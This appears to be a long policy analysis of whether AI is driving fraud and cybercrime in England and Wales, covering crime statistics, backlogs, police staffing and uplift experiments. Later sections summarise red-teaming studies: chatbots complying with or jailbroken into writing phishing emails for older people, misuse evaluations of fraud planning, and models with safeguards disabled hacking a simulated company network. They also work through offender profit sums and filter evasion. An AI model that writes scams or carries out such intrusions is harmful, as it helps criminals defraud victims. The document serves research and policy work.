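
### How better reporting can look like a crime wave

Fewer than a third of frauds in England and Wales are reported, according to the Police Foundation, a policing think tank. With a rate that low, a small change in the share of victims who report produces a large change in the records. If the share rose from 30% to 35%, reports would rise by 17% with no extra crime. Direct fraud reports rose by 15% in the year to June 2026, while Report Fraud was replacing Action Fraud. The new service cut the average time for reviewing a report and updating the victim from 37 days to five, which may have encouraged more people to use it.

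Company data can mislead even more. UK Finance reports rose 79% that year, mainly because the organisation worked more closely with its members. Together with direct reports and those from Cifas, they totalled about 1.75 million, roughly 40% more than a year earlier, and UK Finance supplied around 85% of the increase. The household survey showed an 11% rise, but someone who saw only the combined total might conclude that fraud was surging, perhaps because of AI.

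The recorded count could next fall without any drop in fraud. A bank and its customer can both report the same fraud, and the old system did not remove duplicates. Report Fraud plans to match Cifas reports against its own crime records and cancel the duplicates, then try the same with UK Finance's data, according to ONS. In its *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales*, the Office for Statistics Regulation saw "no credible way" for the recorded figures to become accredited, although it considered them useful for showing the demand on police.

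Victims can also report an offence long after it happens. Investment fraud reports rose by 31% in 2025, to 34,673, and Police Professional's *Rising cost of investment fraud revealed* (2026) links the rise partly to when victims realise what has happened. A scheme can show false profits for months before anyone tries to withdraw money, so some of the 2025 reports probably concern frauds that began earlier.

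### How large an AI effect the counts allow

Household fraud rose by about 40% between the surveys centred on March 2023 and June 2025. If fraud would have stayed level without AI, then AI added about 40% to the number of frauds. If AI caused only the growth outside bank and credit account fraud, it added roughly 350,000 frauds to the 4.15 million that would otherwise have happened, or about 8%. The true effect could also be close to zero, because the survey has no question about what tools offenders used.

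AI could have raised household fraud by more than 40%, because defences improved over part of the same period and fraud might have fallen without AI. For example, the share of people who said they used two-factor authentication rose from 39% to 48% in one year. But AI could have doubled household fraud only if the number of frauds would otherwise have fallen by about 30%. That seems unlikely, given how much fraud outside bank accounts had grown since 2017.

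These figures describe crimes that victims noticed, which may be a small part of what offenders attempt. Someone who uses AI to send a hundred times as many messages adds few incidents to the survey if spam filters and banks stop nearly all of the attempts. The number of people committing fraud could also have changed a lot without affecting the count of incidents.

The survey is also too slow to show much about newer AI tools. Only about a tenth of the crimes behind the latest estimate took place in 2026. The estimate for the year to June 2027 will be the first centred on June 2026, and ONS would publish it in October 2027 if it keeps to this year's timetable.

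## Audits and inspections of backlogs, staffing and rising demand

Surveys estimate how much crime the public experiences, but whether enforcement keeps up also depends on how many reports, devices and court cases staff can process. Auditors and inspectors examine this directly. Their findings are good evidence that agencies are strained, but weak evidence of AI's effect, because several of the backlogs formed before generative AI was widely used and some came from software faults or vacant posts.

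### How triage can hide a growing queue

Suppose a fraud office receives 1,000 reports a week and can handle 900. Its backlog grows by 100 a week, reaching 5,200 after a year and 26,000 after five, and continues to grow at that rate unless the office drops some reports. If staff work in order of arrival, the wait for a new report is the backlog divided by 900, or almost six weeks after one year and 29 weeks after five. Raising capacity to 1,000 a week stops the growth but doesn't reduce the existing backlog. To clear 5,200 reports within a year, the office would need to handle 1,100 a week, 22% more than its original capacity.

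Dropping reports is much cheaper. The table assumes that staff can close a report at triage in almost no time.

| Situation | Reports a week | Handled | Closed at triage | Backlog after a year | Share handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No triage | 1,000 | 900 | 0 | 5,200 | 90% |
| Triage | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 0 | 90% |
| Triage, reports double | 2,000 | 900 | 1,100 | 0 | 45% |
| Triage, a third of staff leave | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 0 | 60% |

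If an office triages reports by closing some without further work, its backlog can stay at zero even if reports double or a third of the staff leave. A short backlog is therefore evidence of adequate capacity only if the office also publishes how many reports it closed this way. Triage does little harm when the closed reports contained no usable leads, but if staff require stronger leads whenever they get busy, they will close many cases they could have solved.

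### Fraud reports in Britain and Ireland

The largest visible backlog in British fraud reporting came from a software fault. Which?'s *Hundreds of thousands of fraud reports delayed in police IT backlog* (2020) found that a breakdown in data sharing between Cifas and the national bureau had held up 300,000 to 400,000 reports for 15 months. According to Computer Weekly's *Know Fraud database became backlog dump*, inspectors had earlier found other reports stuck in the bureau's own database, which had quarantined them as a security risk. Neither case shows that there were too few staff for the number of reports.

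Ireland's backlog looks more like the worked example. In August 2023 the police set up a new system for collecting fraud reports, and by January 2025 they had 20,000 to 30,000 unprocessed reports, according to The Irish Times (2025). The backlog grew by an average of roughly 1,200 to 1,800 reports a month. The national statistics office stopped publishing crime trends until it could measure fraud better. Police believed that banks had failed to report many cases for years, so the backlog does not necessarily mean that fraud increased.

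In England and Wales, triage prevents most of this kind of backlog growth. Action Fraud recorded about 355,000 fraud and computer misuse offences in the year to March 2025, and the bureau sent about 53,000 offences to police forces. At least 302,000 reports, or 5,800 a week, therefore went no further than the bureau. If the bureau had kept them all open, a single year's reports would have created a backlog about as large as the one Which? found.

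Report Fraud's shorter processing time should help investigators, because stolen money moves quickly. But the new average of about five days covers only reports that passed triage, according to *Report Fraud* (Jarvis, 2026), a minister's answer to Parliament in February. The answer has no data on the share that forces went on to investigate. In May, Jarvis added that the service keeps its referral thresholds secret so that criminals cannot learn how to evade justice. That reason is sensible, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the thresholds rise when more reports come in. As under the old system, software analyses the reports first, according to The Record.

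Police forces have also used their own triage to limit work. Seven of the 11 forces HMICFRS inspected for its 2019 review of fraud could not say how many fraud reports they had investigated, according to The Independent. One force took no further action on 96% of the cases it received from the bureau, including some with strong evidence and an identified suspect. An employee said the job was to "reduce demand on investigators". Some forces had set up teams "to suppress demand to match capacity", Professional Security reported. The triage rows in the table describe the same practice, but the cases closed here included solvable ones.

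These findings are old and come from a quarter of the country's forces. By 2021, police and other bodies had carried out ten of the inspectors' 16 recommendations, according to Professional Security. But the problem may not have gone away. In its latest round of inspections, HMICFRS rated no force as good at investigating crime in general, according to the Victims' Commissioner's *Investigation and safeguarding failures must not be compounded by growing pressures* (2026).

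### Waiting for evidence and for a courtroom

A case that gets past triage may wait again while specialists examine phones and computers. About 90% of criminal cases in England and Wales have a digital element, according to the University of Exeter's *“Ineffective” organisation of police digital forensics slowing down investigations*. In 2022, HMICFRS's *How well the police and other agencies use digital forensics* put the national backlog at over 25,000 devices and warned that the count was incomplete. Earlier counts were lower. The Independent reported a backlog of 12,122 devices across 32 forces in early 2020. The Justice Gap's *Police have digital backlog of more than 20,000 devices* gave a total of 21,022, without figures from the two largest forces. The backlog probably grew, but the counts cover different forces, so it is unclear by how much.

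Waiting time depends on both the number of devices waiting and the number that specialists examine each week. Inspectors found that some victims and witnesses had been without their phones for "many months", according to The Record's *British police ‘overwhelmed and ineffective’ at digital forensics, inspectorate report finds*. Triage did not always help. The Exeter researchers studied requests in 35 forces and found that a widely used scoring tool for ranking cases gave officers and specialists extra tasks that affected the speed of their work.

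Evidence can also be lost or damaged after police collect it. More than 30,000 prosecutions collapsed between October 2020 and September 2024 because of lost, damaged or missing evidence, according to a commission on forensic science cited by Computer Weekly. That is about 7,500 a year across all types of crime.

The Crown Court, which tries the more serious cases, had 80,829 open cases on 30 June 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Access to justice* (2026). It completed 27,837 cases in the previous three months, so at that rate the open cases amounted to almost nine months' work. A quarter of its trials that spring were "ineffective", meaning they did not go ahead on the day and had to be rescheduled.

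The Crown Court also shows how a small shortfall builds up. It completed 114,490 cases in 2025, but its backlog rose by 8%, or about 6,000 cases, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2026). Completing 5% more cases would have kept the backlog level. The median age of open cases rose by 23 days (14%) over the year, to roughly 190 days. In early 2026 the backlog fell for the first quarter since 2023, according to the Criminal Bar Association's *Crown Court Backlogs Stabilise* (2026). By the end of June it was slightly above its December level again, so it has roughly levelled off for now.

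The backlog in magistrates' courts, which handle less serious cases, is still growing. They had 380,230 open cases on 30 June 2026, or about three months' work. That was 70% more than at the end of 2019, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026).

Judges can't drop a case just because the court is busy, so a shortage of court time appears in full as a backlog. A shortage of fraud analysts mostly leads to closed reports instead. This difference alone may make the courts look more overloaded than the fraud system.

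### Reports of online child abuse

American technology companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material on their services to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to police around the world. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, about 58,000 a day, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

NCMEC received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon filed 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after detecting suspected abuse images in data for training AI models, and those reports contained nothing about an offender or victim that police could act on. NCMEC's *Generative AI* page now gives more than 400,000 for 2025, apparently because it leaves out Amazon's reports. About 182,000 of the 1.5 million reports involved offenders who possessed AI-generated abuse material, made it or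 tried to make it.

AI's share of all reports is therefore 7%, 2% or 0.9%, depending on the count. The lowest figure is the best guide to how much work AI offenders create for police. AI-linked reports still rose sixfold in a year on the middle count, though this may partly reflect better detection by companies.

The total number of reports is a poor guide to how much abuse there is. It fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because companies began to bundle reports about the same viral content, according to Fight the New Drug, a campaign group. Reports of online enticement, in which someone contacts a child for sexual purposes, then rose by 158% in 2025. NCMEC links that rise partly to a 2024 law that required companies to report enticement for the first time. These reports are new work for police even if the crime itself has not grown.

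NCMEC's triage is more transparent than the British fraud system's. In 2025 its staff and systems marked more than 53,000 reports as urgent, about one in 400. They labelled another 4.5 million as informational, either because the reporting company had provided too little information or because the images had already circulated widely. More than a tenth of company reports contained too little information to show where the offence had happened, so NCMEC could not refer them to a particular police force.

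Software saves staff a lot of this work by recognising known images. Only 48% of the images that companies submitted in 2025 were unique. AI could make the software less useful, because a newly generated image matches no known image and a person may have to look at it. NCMEC's analysts also have to judge whether the child in a new image is real and in danger, which realistic fakes make harder.

### How many people work on fraud

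About 1.4% of the police workforce in England and Wales specialises in economic or cyber crime. *Cyber crime surges faster than police staffing in England* (Knowles, 2026) reports a law firm's count, based on Home Office data, of 1,970 full-time staff in economic crime roles and 1,288.5 in cyber crime roles. Economic crime staff make up 0.8% of the workforce, while fraud makes up about 45% of crime measured by survey.

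Both percentages only approximate the share of staff who work on fraud. The economic crime category includes people who investigate money laundering and confiscate the proceeds of drug trafficking, according to the Home Office's *Police*, an answer to Parliament. It also leaves out ordinary detectives, who handle many fraud cases. Skidmore (2025), in *A ‘victimless crime’?*, found that general investigation teams handled all or most fraud cases in 22 of 32 forces. Three forces had no officers dedicated to fraud, according to Police Professional's *New report calls for overhaul of fraud policing*. Around 1% is a reasonable guess for the true share.

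The number of staff in specialist teams rose by 31% in five years, by the law firm's count, while recorded fraud and computer misuse offences rose by 88%, so the number of offences per employee went from 311 to 448. Some of that increase may come from fuller reporting by banks. Even so, 448 offences a year is about two for every working day, and no investigator could handle that many without closing nearly all of them.

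The police workforce as a whole fell by 0.6% to the equivalent of 234,441 full-time workers in the year to March 2026, according to the Home Office's *Police workforce, England and Wales* (2026). Neighbourhood policing grew by 22% over the same year because the government had set aside £200 million for it. The number of officers in investigation roles rose by 4% to 23,676, though they cover many kinds of crime.

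Canada's national police, electronic intelligence agency and telecoms regulator lacked the capacity and tools to enforce laws against cyberattacks, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Combatting Cybercrime* (2024). The police had trouble filling jobs in their cyber teams, where 30% of posts were vacant in January 2024, according to CTV News' *From deleting evidence to dismissing reports, audit finds Canadian agencies fall short*. Filling every vacancy would have raised the teams' staffing by 43%, a larger increase than British specialist teams achieved in five years.

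The Canadian audit also shows how much demand could rise without AI. Reported fraud losses more than tripled between 2020 and 2022, to C$531 million, before generative AI tools were widely available. The country's fraud centre estimated that victims report only 5% to 10% of cybercrime, so fuller reporting alone could add a lot of work. According to CTV News, a police coordination centre sent most of its notifications to victims within a day, but auditors wanted it to put urgent cases first.

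### How fast the enforcement ratio could fall

If enforcement and offending each grow at a steady rate, the enforcement ratio after *t* years is:

ratio after *t* years = starting ratio × ((1 + enforcement growth) / (1 + offence growth))^*t*

The government expects total police funding to grow by an average of 1.7% a year in real terms between 2025–26 and 2028–29, according to the National Audit Office's *Police productivity* (2025). If enforcement grows at the same rate and offences grow by 11% a year, as household fraud did in the latest survey, the ratio of enforcement to offences falls by about 8.4% a year (1.017/1.11 = 0.916) and halves in about eight years. If offences instead grow by 3.2% a year, the survey's average since 2017, the ratio falls by about 1.5% a year and halves in about 47 years.

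Other measures of enforcement growth give very different answers.

| Enforcement grows in line with | Yearly growth | Halving time if offences grow 3.2% a year | Halving time if offences grow 11% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total police workforce, latest year | −0.6% | 18 years | 6 years |
| Planned police funding | 1.7% | 47 years | 8 years |
| Economic and cyber crime staff, past five years | 5.5% | never (the ratio rises) | 14 years |

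The choice of growth rate matters so much because the ratio depends on the gap between growth in offences and growth in funding. With funding growing by 1.7% a year, that gap is 1.5 percentage points if offences grow by 3.2% and 9.3 points if they grow by 11%. An error of one point therefore matters far more at the lower rate. If offences grew by 2.2% a year instead of 3.2%, the ratio would take about 140 years to halve instead of 47. Using 10% instead of 11% would only change the halving time from about eight years to nine.

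Neither offence growth rate is a forecast. The 11% figure comes from one year of a survey with sampling error, and the 3.2% figure is an average of several flat years and a recent jump. The higher rate may prove closer to actual growth if AI keeps making fraud easier, but there is not yet enough survey data to tell.

The difference would also be hard to detect for some time. The latest ratio is one charge per 760 surveyed frauds. If enforcement grew 1.7% a year for five years, the ratio would become one in 820 at the lower rate of offence growth and one in 1,180 at the higher rate. A single very large case could hide either change.

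The formula's weakest assumption is that enforcement follows the budget. Spotlight on Corruption's *Making the most of police reform to tackle money laundering* (2026) reports that fraud charges rose by 49% in the year to March 2025, far faster than any budget, yet fraud prosecutions that year were 42% below their long-term median. The 1.7% may also be too high, because the National Audit Office expects pay rises and inflation to absorb the extra money. But better technology could let the same staff handle more cases. The formula also counts offences rather than offenders, so it exaggerates the loss of deterrence if each offender commits more offences.

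### What more money could buy

Police funding in England and Wales was £19.9 billion in 2025–26, and about 77% of it goes on pay, according to the National Audit Office. That leaves little for equipment, and the Home Office cut its funding for new technology and productivity from £105 million to £50 million that year. It has promised over £250 million for its fraud strategy between 2026 and 2029, about £83 million a year, or 0.4% of police funding. Part of that money will pay for public awareness campaigns and a £31 million centre where police, intelligence agencies and companies share data.

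Funding for a specific team can add staff fairly quickly. The National Fraud Squad, a group of specialist investigators spread across several agencies, grew from about 300 people in May 2023 to about 500 in March 2025, according to Johnson (2025), in *Economic Crime*. The initial 300 included existing investigators, so the squad's full size overstates how many people the funding added.

Experience takes time to build, and officers with less than five years' service make up 29% of all police officers but 61% of resignations. In Skidmore's survey of 252 police officers and staff, half did not believe that officers had the skills to investigate fraud. The College of Policing's *Fraud, cyber and economic crime training available* (2026) lists a free one-hour online course for frontline staff. The course may help an officer take a useful report from a victim, but it won't teach them to trace money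 through a chain of accounts.

Higher pay could help police keep the specialists they train. The National Crime Agency, which leads the fight against organised crime, has had trouble recruiting and keeping technical staff since it began, and Spotlight on Corruption blames this largely on the government's failure to fund the agency's pay structure. A force that trains forensic accountants and cyber specialists but doesn't pay them enough to stay may lose them to banks and technology companies.

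Extra funding helps police much less when they need evidence from abroad, as they do in many fraud cases. A British force can hire more people to write requests for bank records, but a foreign authority decides when to answer and whether to arrest anyone. A police witness told a London committee that for many offenders abroad, criminal justice outcomes are "not practical or proportionate", according to Professional Security. In these cases, police would probably do more good by spending extra money on blocking payments and closing accounts.

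Court hearings need judges, lawyers and courtrooms, so adding only one of these may achieve little. New criminal courts should open in the City of London in 2027, and better court procedures are due by early 2029 under the fraud strategy. If new detectives lead to more charges before then, the extra defendants will join the Crown Court's existing queue, and convictions will rise later than charges.

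## Experiments on how much AI helps a single offender

Experiments can measure how much faster one offender can work with AI, which audits and victim surveys cannot. They compare what people achieve with and without an AI tool, and the difference is called uplift. But the conditions are artificial, and most experiments stop at a click or a compromised computer, well before anyone has stolen money.

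### Phishing emails

Phishing means sending messages that trick people into clicking a link or giving away information. It suits experiments because researchers can send a harmless link and count the clicks. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) compared emails written by GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, with emails that people designed using expert rules, and tested them on 112 participants. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar comparison on 101 people, who were recruited mainly through universities and told to expect marketing emails.

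| Share of recipients who clicked | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic phishing email | 19–28% | 12% |
| AI alone | 30–44% | 54% |
| Human experts | 69–79% | 54% |
| AI combined with human expertise | 43–81% | 56% |

AI caught up with the experts in a year, but only about half of the change came from better AI results. The rest came from a drop of 15 to 25 percentage points in the click rate on the experts' emails. Human skill presumably did not decline that much in a year, so differences in the recipients and the emails probably affect click rates a lot.

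The 2024 groups had about 25 people each, enough to show that the AI emails beat the generic one, but the true difference between AI and the experts could exceed 25 points in either direction. Their tasks also differed, since the AI tool researched each recipient and wrote a separate email, while the experts wrote one email about a research project that would appeal to their whole group.

The clearest gain was in time. Researching one person and writing to them took about 34 minutes by hand and under three minutes when a person checked the AI's work. When nobody checked it, the computing cost about four cents per person contacted.

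Heiding and Lermen (2025), working with Reuters journalists, tested a more vulnerable group in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* They sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 people clicked. That is 11% of the volunteers but 4.5% of the emails, since most people received more than one. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. No group received human-written emails for comparison, so the test cannot measure how much AI helps an offender. It does show that text from ordinary chatbots can deceive some older people.

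Meta's model got clicks on 8 of 91 emails and OpenAI's on none of 33, but these samples are too small to show that either is more persuasive. It is more useful to compare how often the models complied with requests to write scam messages. Of six models, Anthropic's and OpenAI's complied least often. Each of the other four complied at least 70% of the time with at least one type of request, so an offender refused by one chatbot can switch to another.

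### Conversations that last for days

Romance and investment scams often depend on weeks of friendly messages, so labour is their main cost. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) tested whether AI could do this work. For seven days, 22 people exchanged messages with two partners, one human and one AI, believing both were human. When each partner later made a request, 46% of participants complied with the AI's and 18% with the human's. Participants also reported more trust in the AI, a statistically significant difference.

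The gap in compliance comes to about six people and depends on the skill of the human operators. An experienced scammer might have done better. But AI could change this kind of fraud even if it were only as persuasive as a person. Scam operations make workers handle dozens of chats at once, and a lone offender with equally persuasive software could run as many without workers.

### Planning a whole fraud

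The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, studied the advice chatbots give to would-be fraudsters. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models fixed sequences of questions about romance scams, impersonating a chief executive, and identity theft. The questions ran from planning to avoiding detection. Another AI model graded 20,088 sets of answers on scales the researchers had developed with police and policy experts.

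About 88% of the models' answers were refusals or general information that an offender could not act on, and 5.6% contained ready-to-use material. For models retrained to remove their safeguards, the ready-to-use share was 22.5%. Questions that disguised their purpose also got more help than questions that stated it.

An offender can get more help than the low average suggests by asking repeatedly and keeping the best answer. If each answer from a model without safeguards had an independent 22.5% chance of being usable, ten attempts would produce at least one usable answer 92% of the time. Real answers are not independent, though, because a model that fails on one question will often fail on a similar one. A fraud also needs help at several stages, so one usable answer may not be enough. The study predates GPT-6 and covers only text.

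### Breaking into a company network

AI's results in hacking tests have improved much faster. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed. The times and costs below come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

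| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Several test conditions made the attack easier than it would be for a member of the public. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking. The network had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, but no passwords, so they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. This gave the models less to search but fewer ways in.

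Other conditions put the models at a disadvantage, such as the lack of internet access. The institute regards the results as a minimum and thinks the models can probably do more.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which suggests that it would beat this particular network at least three-quarters of the time. The result is much weaker evidence about other networks, because all the runs had the same target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a broader test on real software and hardware, in which GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category. That is also a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved between 14% and 17% on the first three levels.

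### What an untrained person could do with these tools

None of these hacking results measures how much the model helps a beginner. Measuring that would require giving untrained people the same target, some with the model and some without, and comparing how far they got. The Zero Energy test had no human participants.

An offender's skill may well matter little, because the models worked from a high-level goal, planned the attack themselves and built their own tools when needed. A beginner with the same unrestricted model might only have to name a target and pay for the model's use.

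The main difficulty for an offender is getting access to the unrestricted model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and vets people who want broader access for security work, according to Thesis9. A beginner is less likely than an expert to get past those controls, notice when the model has made a mistake or know what to do with stolen data.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could remove the first of these obstacles. They trailed the best closed models by between four and seven months on the institute's hacking tests, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. If that gap held, a downloadable model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would arrive between about March and June 2027. The AI Security Institute warns that the gap may not hold, because its comparison does not predict whether open models will match the most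 recent jumps. Price is unlikely to stop anyone. A test run of the same length on the institute's simulated networks cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open one. (These are costs per attempt, so a cheap model that usually fails may still be expensive per success.)

The phishing studies also suggest that skill still matters. The researchers estimate that the tool behind the "fully automated" emails of 2024 took about 260 hours to develop. The 2025 emails to older people came straight from ordinary chatbots, so they were closer to what a beginner could produce. Recipients clicked on 54% of the automated emails and 4.5% of the chatbot ones. The two groups of recipients were too different for a fair comparison, but the work that went into the tool probably explains part of the gap.

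Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, expects most criminals to get around this by renting services with AI tools that someone else has already built and tested, rather than by discovering new software flaws themselves. This is a forecast based on public threat reports, not an experiment. If it is right, the 260 hours matter much less, because one skilled developer can do that work once for hundreds of customers.

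### The offender's sum

Whether an attempt is worth making depends on a simple calculation:

expected profit per attempt = (chance of success × gain) − cost

Heiding and colleagues found that about 54% of people clicked on personalised phishing emails. They had no reliable figure for how many clicks lead to a payment, so they borrowed one from legitimate marketing, 2.35%. Multiplying the two gives a 1.27% chance of success, or one payment for every 79 emails. Without AI, each email takes 34 minutes to research and write. If the offender's time is worth $5.47 an hour, the average wage in Russia, that email costs about $3.11, including a cent for sending. With AI, it costs about 14 cents, which covers one minute of the offender's time and five cents for computing and sending.

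The table applies these costs to victims who could lose different amounts. Its last column assumes that AI emails work half as well as handmade ones.

| Gain from a successful fraud | Profit per attempt, by hand | With AI, same success rate | With AI, half the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | −$2.48 | $0.49 | $0.18 |
| $200 | −$0.57 | $2.40 | $1.13 |
| $1,000 | $9.58 | $12.55 | $6.20 |

A personalised attempt made by hand is profitable only if the victim could lose at least $245. With AI, that threshold falls to $11 if the success rate stays the same, and to $22 if it halves. This makes it worthwhile to approach people with little money individually. Police who sort reports by harm will also tend to rank these victims' cases low.

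For the $1,000 victim, a less effective AI email earns less per attempt than a handmade one. The offender would still choose AI, because they can make 34 AI attempts in the time one handmade attempt takes.

The marketing figure is the weakest number here. The researchers also tried rates between 0.6% and 7.9%, which gave thresholds of about $3 to $44 with AI and about $73 to $960 by hand. AI lowers the threshold by the same proportion at every rate because it changes only the cost of the attempt.

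Heiding and colleagues concluded that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable, but their comparison overstates how much time human offenders need. They counted 30 minutes of work for every expert email, even though the experiment used one email for the whole group. If those 30 minutes are spread over 24 recipients, each email takes 75 seconds, close to the one minute for AI. At the Russian wage, this turns the experts' loss of $2 an hour into a profit of about $77, compared with $95 for AI. They also counted 15 minutes for each generic email, which a real offender would copy to thousands of people. AI's advantage is therefore largest where the targets have so little in common that each needs a separate approach.

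An offender who builds the AI tool must also recover the development cost, which the researchers estimate at $16,120 for 260 hours of work. At their middle estimates, recovering it would take about 10,200 targets. If a coding assistant cut the work to 26 hours, it would take about 1,000.

The same calculation applies to hacking, with larger amounts. Suppose each attempt on a real company costs $168, as in the Zero Energy test, and one in 50 ends in a ransom payment. The offender breaks even at a ransom of $8,400, which many small firms could pay. At GPT-6 Astra's cost of $429 per attempt, the break-even ransom would be $21,450. The one-in-50 rate is invented, but cheaper attempts lower the break-even ransom at any fixed success rate, which is consistent with Koch's expectation that cheaper attacks will reach companies that once seemed too small to justify the effort.

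### When moving the money becomes the limit

A fraudster who persuades a victim to pay still has to receive the money, move it before the bank reacts and turn it into something spendable. This may mean paying other people for the use of their accounts. AI does much less to reduce these costs, which the phishing calculation leaves out. They can be added to the sum:

expected profit per attempt = chance of success × (gain − cost of moving the money) − cost of the attempt

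Suppose it costs $40 to move each payment. The smallest worthwhile gain is then $285 by hand and $51 with AI. Even if AI made attempts free, it would not be worth deceiving a victim who could lose less than $40.

The number of payments an offender can obtain may matter more than the cost of obtaining each one. In 160 hours of work a month, a fraudster could send about 280 personalised emails by hand and receive three or four payments. With AI, the fraudster could send 9,600 emails in the same time and receive about 122 payments. At the researchers' average of $136 a payment, monthly takings would rise from about $490 to $16,600, or 34-fold.

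But if the fraudster's accounts can receive only 20 payments a month before banks close them, takings stop at $2,720, less than six times the original amount. The fraudster reaches that limit after 26 hours of work, and sending more emails after that brings in no more money.

An offender would do best to spend the remaining time looking for richer victims. Twenty payments of $1,000 bring in far more than twenty of $136 and need no more accounts. Easier attempts would, on their own, lead offenders to target poorer people, but a shortage of accounts gives them a reason to target richer ones instead. Victims' losses could therefore grow even if the number of successful frauds did not.

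### Filters, suspicion, bans and arrest

The 2024 phishing study tested only emails that reached participants, and the researchers had adjusted the generic email until the services they tested accepted it. In practice, filters stop many messages. The same study found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails. If a filter blocked that share, the smallest gain that would make phishing with AI worthwhile would rise from $11 to about $405, which is higher than the threshold for handmade emails without a filter.

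A mail service might not be able to use such a strict filter. The model raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the actual false-alarm rate could have been as high as 15%. Few people would accept losing that much of their real mail. Heiding and Lermen also point out that offenders can use the same models to revise a message until it passes the filter.

Repeated attempts create suspicion as well. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) modelled an attacker who sends several phishing messages to one organisation and succeeds if somebody clicks before any person or program raises an alarm. Each extra message improves the chance of a click but also the chance of an alarm:

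chance of an undetected click = [1 − (1 − *c*)^*N*] × [(1 − *h*)(1 − *m*)]^*N*

Here *N* is the number of messages, *c* the chance that a recipient clicks, *h* the chance that a person reports a message and *m* the chance that software detects it. The values below are assumed in the model, not measured.

| Situation | *c* | *h* | *m* | Best number of messages | Chance of an undetected click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
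| No AI | 3% | 1.5% | 1% | 26 | 28% |
| AI writes the messages | 30% | 0.5% | 1% | 9 | 84% |
| AI writes them and detection improves | 30% | 0.5% | 25% | 2 | 28% |

Better detection brings the attacker's chance of success back to 28% per organisation. But the attacker now needs two messages per organisation instead of 26, so could approach 13 times as many organisations with the same number of emails. Defenders would have to push the chance below 28% to keep the total number of break-ins from rising.

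AI companies can also close an offender's account. This probably hinders hacking more than phishing, because a company has far longer to notice misuse during a 15-hour attack than during a request for one short email. AI companies can't ban someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, but banks, email services and website hosts can still cut that person off.

Finally, nobody in these experiments risked arrest. Suppose that one phishing email in a million led to an arrest, and that the offender would pay $50,000 to avoid it. The risk would then add five cents to the cost of each email, as much as computing and sending cost together. An offender who sent 9,600 emails a month would face an 11% risk of arrest over a year, compared with 0.3% for someone who sent 280 by hand. These figures assume that each additional email carries the same risk, but the risk per email would fall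 if police had no time to follow up the extra reports.

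## Observed criminal use of AI

Experiments measure what offenders could do with AI, but offenders may not bother to learn the tools, or may find that an older method works just as well. Underground forums, AI companies' records and known cases give some idea of what offenders do in practice. This evidence, up to mid-2026, suggests that AI had a large effect on a few offenders who already knew how to hack and a modest effect on the rest. Cases from autumn 2026 give more reason to think that beginners are catching up.

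### Posts on underground forums

The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, a university research group, holds more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, used this collection to study how criminals had adopted AI. They searched for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt" and kept the 97,895 threads that began between 1 November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, and 10 December 2025.

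Software grouped the threads by subject so the researchers could follow each one over time. Two researchers also read 3,203 threads closely: 300 they chose at random, 300 they chose from across the subjects, and 2,603 that a small language model had identified as discussions of AI coding. One researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions.

The language model chose 81% of the threads that the researchers read closely. The researchers warn that these threads alone would have been misleading, because they exaggerate how much forum members talk about coding with AI. But that bias makes the main finding more convincing, because even in a sample full of people discussing AI coding, there was little sign that it had turned beginners into capable hackers.

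Hughes and colleagues describe two possible futures, as upper and lower limits on how far AI might change cybercrime. In the first, which they call the Stand-Alone Complex, one person runs a packaged crime gang in which AI agents do most of the work. Today, separate groups specialise in parts of that work, such as breaking into computers or renting out networks of infected machines, and sell these services to each other.

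They call the second future "vibercrime", after "vibe coding", describing a program to a chatbot and using whatever code it writes. In it, amateurs enter the market with fragile software they don't understand, skilled people work somewhat faster, and the business otherwise changes little.

For police, one arrest could stop a whole packaged gang, whereas vibercrime would require many separate investigations.

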